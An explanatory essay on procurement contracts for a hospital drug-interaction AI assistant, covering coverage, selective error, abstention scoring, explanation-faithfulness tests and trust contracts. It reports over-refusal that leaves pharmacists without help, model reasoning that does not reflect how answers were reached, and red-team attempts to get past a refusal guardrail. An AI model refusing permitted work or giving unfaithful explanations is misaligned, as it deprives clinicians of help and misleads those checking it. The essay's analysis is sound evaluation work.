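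In the EU model clauses for AI procurement, the annex on accuracy contains only an instruction to describe the required levels. Sanchez-Graells, in *No meaningful progress on EU model clauses for AI procurement*, complains that the article on accuracy has barely changed between versions. The supplier promises to cover intellectual property and data protection claims against the buyer, but there is no mention of claims by injured patients.

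Lawyers who advise American hospitals recommend filling that kind of gap with numbers. Epstein Becker Green's *Health Care AI Vendor Agreements Checklist* calls for specific performance metrics instead of broad guarantees of accuracy. Thompson Coburn's *Let's Talk About Warranties in AI Transactions for Health Care Organizations* advises wording warranties with particular care because AI tools are probabilistic and depend heavily on the customer's inputs. In the specimen, the device maker promises a measured rate on a described set of lists rather than a correct answer for each patient.

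### Coverage and selective error

The assistant answered only 800 of the 1,000 lists, so its error rate should be given alongside its coverage, the share of requests that a system answers. Selective error is the error rate among those answered requests.

Coverage = answered ÷ requests = 800 ÷ 1,000 = 80%

Selective error = wrong ÷ answered = 16 ÷ 800 = 2%

*Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models* (2026) traces this idea to Chow's 1970 work on when a classifier should decline to decide, given how bad a mistake would be compared with declining.

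A maker can reduce selective error by setting the assistant to answer only when it is more confident, so that it refuses more requests. The table shows what might happen if the maker did this.

| Setting | Answered | Wrong | Coverage | Selective error | True error rate could be as high as |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Specimen | 800 | 16 | 80% | 2% | 3.0% |
| Cautious | 400 | 4 | 40% | 1% | 2.3% |
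| Very cautious | 100 | 0 | 10% | 0% | 3.0% |

The very cautious setting made no errors in its 100 answers, but it left pharmacists without help on the other 900 lists. With so few answers, its true error rate could be as high as the specimen's.

*Agentic Behavior Engineering* (2026) describes a method for specifying AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks with software tools. Its contracts have five parts: preconditions, inputs, acceptable outcomes, a grading procedure and operating limits. The acceptable outcomes can include declining a request or passing it to a person, and any of them satisfies the contract. That is sensible for a single difficult request, but if passing the case to a person were acceptable for every request, an agent that did nothing else could comply. The specimen contract should therefore set a minimum coverage, perhaps 75%, as well as a maximum error rate.

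A scoring rule can help a hospital choose between settings. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues, 2026) uses a confidence threshold τ. A correct answer earns 1 − τ, a wrong answer loses τ and a refusal scores zero, so answering is worthwhile only if the chance of being right is greater than τ. At a threshold of 0.95, one mistake cancels 19 correct answers (0.95 ÷ 0.05). The next table counts each correct answer as one point.

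| Setting | If a mistake cancels 19 correct answers | If it cancels 49 | If it cancels 99 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specimen | 480 | 0 | −800 |
| Cautious | 320 | 200 | 0 |
| Very cautious | 100 | 100 | 100 |

Each setting is best under one of these penalties. The right setting depends on how much harm a mistake does, so the hospital should decide the penalty before it sees the results.

Combining all mistakes in one rate can hide the dangerous ones. If only 16 of the 800 answered lists contained a serious interaction, a program that reported "no serious interaction" every time would also have a selective error of 2%, even though it missed all 16. The specimen therefore gives the rate of missed interactions separately.

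Buyers should compare products at the same coverage, as *Strong yet Controllable LLM Abstention without Learning to Abstain* (2026) recommends. *When Should a Language Model Trust Itself?* (2026) reports that, at 80% coverage on one set of test questions, a small model's error rate fell from 36.9% to 27.1% when the researchers used a better measure of confidence to decide which answers to keep. Both rates are far too high for a hospital, but the improvement is real because the model answered the same share of questions each time.

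A confidence measure that works in one setting may fail in another. Terven and colleagues trained a filter on one set of trivia questions, where it raised average coverage from 20.2% to 30.9% and reduced the error rate from 23.0% to 14.5%. When they applied it without adjustment to a different set of questions, it still did better than the simpler filter they compared it with, but refusing every question would have scored better under their scoring rule. Figures from one hospital may likewise not hold at another, as with Epic's sepsis model.

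### The explanation clause

The device maker can be fairly sure which source the assistant cited, but not what caused the answer. The specimen therefore treats sources and reasoning differently:

> The assistant shows the passage it cites for each interaction it reports. Pharmacists may check that passage and rely on it as if they had found it themselves. The assistant's written reasoning may help them assess the answer, but it does not prove how the assistant reached that answer.

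The clause doesn't promise that the source is right. In *Faithfulness vs. Safety*, Mo, Venkatayogi and colleagues (2026) replaced the treatments in clinical trials with made-up words or toxic substances, then asked models questions about the trials. The models overwhelmingly accepted this evidence and answered confidently. So the device maker should also limit the assistant to a list of sources that the hospital has approved, and keep that list up to date.

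The European Commission's model clauses go much further, with an optional promise that the supplier will provide all the information required to explain how the system produced a particular output and let affected people verify it. A device maker that rents its model probably couldn't keep that promise. The model's developer might not be able to either, because in tests the reasoning that models give has often not matched how they reached their answers.

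A stronger promise would need a test. Suppose the device maker wants to promise that when the assistant gives a patient's poor kidney function as a reason for a warning, the kidney result really did affect the warning. It could test this in three steps:

1. Collect several hundred lists where the assistant gives a patient detail, such as a kidney result or a dose, as a reason.
2. Remove that detail or change it to a normal value, run each list several times, and count how often the warning changes.
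3. Add a misleading remark to other lists, such as "the consultant has approved this combination", and count how often the answer changes without the explanation mentioning the remark.

*Right Answer, Wrong Reason* (2026) uses the method in the second step to test clinical decision support models. It deletes text from the input and records whether the answer changes, on the grounds that accuracy and consistency are misleading signs of a faithful explanation. This shows whether a detail mattered, but not how the model used it.

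The runs must be repeated because answers vary even when the input stays the same. When Normand and colleagues reran their model on patients it had first cleared, it cleared them only 63% of the time, so a single changed answer proves little. A detail can also matter without changing the answer. If the dose and the patient's kidney function each make an interaction dangerous, removing either detail may leave the warning in place. The device maker would have to analyze such cases separately, or it would count accurate explanations as failures.

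Until a product passes a test like this, its reasoning is more useful for rejecting answers than for confirming them. The model in the English study gave wrong ingredients for a brand of heart drug three times, once stating that it contained an opioid. A pharmacist who read that would have good reason to distrust the warning. Correct ingredients would have been much weaker evidence that the warning was right.

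### Estimating trustworthiness from other evidence

A hospital considering the assistant has no results from its own patients yet, but Shen (2022), in *Trust in AI*, offers a way to think about the evidence it does have. Building on the idea of contractual trust, Shen defines a trust contract by the data the system has to perform on, the tasks it has to do with them, and a test of whether it has succeeded. For the specimen, these are the hospital's discharge lists, the search for interactions, and the limits on errors and refusals.

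Shen then defines a trustworthiness score as the probability that the system will succeed on the contract, given the available evidence:

Trustworthiness = P(success on the contract | evidence)

Shen calls each piece of evidence, together with the conclusion it supports, a "behavior certificate". If the hospital can test the assistant on a random sample of its own lists, it can estimate the score directly. Otherwise it has to infer the score from other tests, which Shen considers weaker.

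Bayes' theorem shows how much weaker. Suppose the hospital starts out thinking the assistant has a 50% chance of meeting the contract there. The assistant has passed the same test at another hospital. A product that would succeed at the first hospital passes elsewhere 90% of the time, but one that would fail there still passes elsewhere 45% of the time, because the patients are different. The score is then:

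(0.5 × 0.9) ÷ (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.45) = 67%

If the hospital ran the test on its own lists instead, a product that would fail in use might pass only 10% of the time. A pass would then raise the score to 90%. These figures are invented, and a real hospital would have to guess its own, but the calculation shows why a good result from elsewhere shouldn't be treated as conclusive.

Shen suggests grading each certificate from 1 to 5 for correctness, relevance to the contract and how easily people can understand it. A high score on a medical exam might get a 4 for correctness and a 1 for relevance to discharge lists. The published studies of medication safety would score somewhat better. Normand and colleagues used real patients, though from general practice, and Ceylan and colleagues studied drug interactions in intensive care, which the specimen excludes. *RxSafeBench* (Zhao, Xu and colleagues,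 2025) used simulated consultations and found that models had trouble with interactions and unsuitable drugs, especially when the text only implied the risk. This finding is still useful to the hospital because it suggests which lists to include in its own test.

Shen's most controversial claim is that people don't need to understand how a model works to trust it. In principle, they only need to be able to run it whenever they like, on any cases they choose. Explanations can help, particularly in finding weaknesses, but the user then also has to decide whether to trust that the explanation is accurate. This fits the evidence on clinicians and explanations fairly well, and it supports the specimen's emphasis on test results.

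But being free to run a model does little to reveal rare failures, which may take thousands of cases to find. Shen also treats a model as a fixed function that gives the same output whenever it gets the same input and settings. This is true of a program stored on the hospital's own computer, but a developer can replace a rented model overnight, and any certificate for the old model may then no longer be valid. The developer's promise to keep the version fixed makes Shen's approach workable for a rented model.

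### Where the specimen could fail

A device maker could set the limits on use to protect itself instead of the patient. Physicians Practice (2026) reports that broad disclaimers from AI vendors are already standard, and a long list of excluded uses could serve the same purpose. Suppose a hospital discharges 2,000 patients a month, 1,000 of whom fall within the specimen's stated use. A rival maker accepts only the 400 patients on five drugs or fewer, and its product gives answers for 380 of them and gets two wrong. Its coverage of 95% and selective error of 0.5% both look better than the specimen's, but it helps with only 19% of the hospital's patients, compared with 40% for the specimen.

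The contract should therefore state what share of all the hospital's patients gets an answer. It could also let the maker rely on an exclusion only if the scope check tries to enforce it. These rules would show the buyer how narrow the product is. Makers should still be free to offer a narrow product, because leaving out patients nobody has tested it on is often the honest thing to do.

Even a fair contract does little if nobody reads it. Many medical practices sign agreements with AI vendors without clear answers about what happens if a recommendation contributes to a clinical error, according to Medical Economics (2026). The scope check and suspension rule in the specimen contract work even if some pharmacists don't read it. The purchasing committee needs the full text, while a pharmacist could see one line beside each result: "Second check only. Missed 12 of 100 serious interactions in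 testing."

The reliance clause is harder to enforce because it depends on pharmacists reviewing each list themselves first. Even if they have to enter their own findings before seeing the assistant's, a busy pharmacist could tick "none" without looking. The hospital could detect this by testing whether pharmacists find fewer interactions on their own after six months with the assistant than at the start. If so, the assistant's check has begun to replace theirs, and the hospital may be less safe than it appears from its error figures.

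Test results also go out of date. Fixing the version guards against changes to the model, but not against new drugs, new guidelines or a new ward of older patients. A model unchanged for 18 months has no information about a drug approved last month. The specimen's scope check should stop a list with an unfamiliar drug, but it missed 10 of the 200 out-of-scope lists in testing. Giving the results an expiry date, after which the maker has to repeat the test or stop quoting the results, would be safer.

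Monthly reviews would catch some problems sooner, and so would people outside the company. Participants in the MHRA workshop described clinicians and the health system as "smoke detectors" for products that drift outside their purpose. They suggested a reporting scheme like those software companies use for security flaws. The specimen could include such a scheme, with a deadline for the maker to reply to reports.

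Tasks that nobody foresaw are the hardest problem for a contract. A pharmacist who sees a warning will naturally ask which drug to use instead, and the underlying model could probably suggest one. The specimen excludes that question, so the assistant has to refuse it even when its answer would have been good. The maker could record these refusals. If 120 of 200 refused requests asked for a replacement drug, the maker would have a good reason to test that task next and add it to the contract. *Agentic Behavior Engineering* keeps limits that change faster than the rest of a contract in a separate document with its own version number.

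This process is slow, and it turns a general-purpose model into a list of separately tested tasks. The promises in the developer's layer (a fixed version, notice of changes, a list of known failures and access to logs) are useful whatever the customer builds. A developer can make them now, but it can't honestly state an error rate for a task that nobody has tested.

### The disqualification statement

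The "disqualification statement" suggested at the MHRA workshop turns the specimen around, because the maker explains why its product isn't a medical device instead of promising that it does a medical task well. Suppose the device maker also sells a program that rewrites the discharge list as a plain-language leaflet for the patient. Its statement might read:

> This program rewrites a list of medicines in plain language. It does not check the medicines or advise on treatment, so it is not a medical device. If a user asks about an interaction, it declines and refers the user to a pharmacist. Testers tried 300 times to get such advice and succeeded nine times.

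The last sentence goes beyond what the participants proposed, but readers need it to tell whether the guardrail works. It makes the statement a small trust contract about refusals. The rest of the product would have to match the statement. Participants thought words such as "assess", "screen" and "estimate" tended to imply a medical purpose, and that makers should avoid names like "Clinical Companion" for tools that aren't clinical.

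A patient can't tell from a disqualification statement whether the leaflet is accurate, and a leaflet that gave double the correct dose could do serious harm. The statement could also mislead people by looking official. Participants had a similar worry about the lowest class of medical device, whose makers certify themselves and may then present the registration as a mark of quality.

The MHRA wouldn't enforce the statement, but a hospital could copy it into its purchase contract, along with a right to suspend the program if more than, say, 5% of test attempts succeed. Someone who downloads a wellness app at home has no such contract and would have to take the maker's word.
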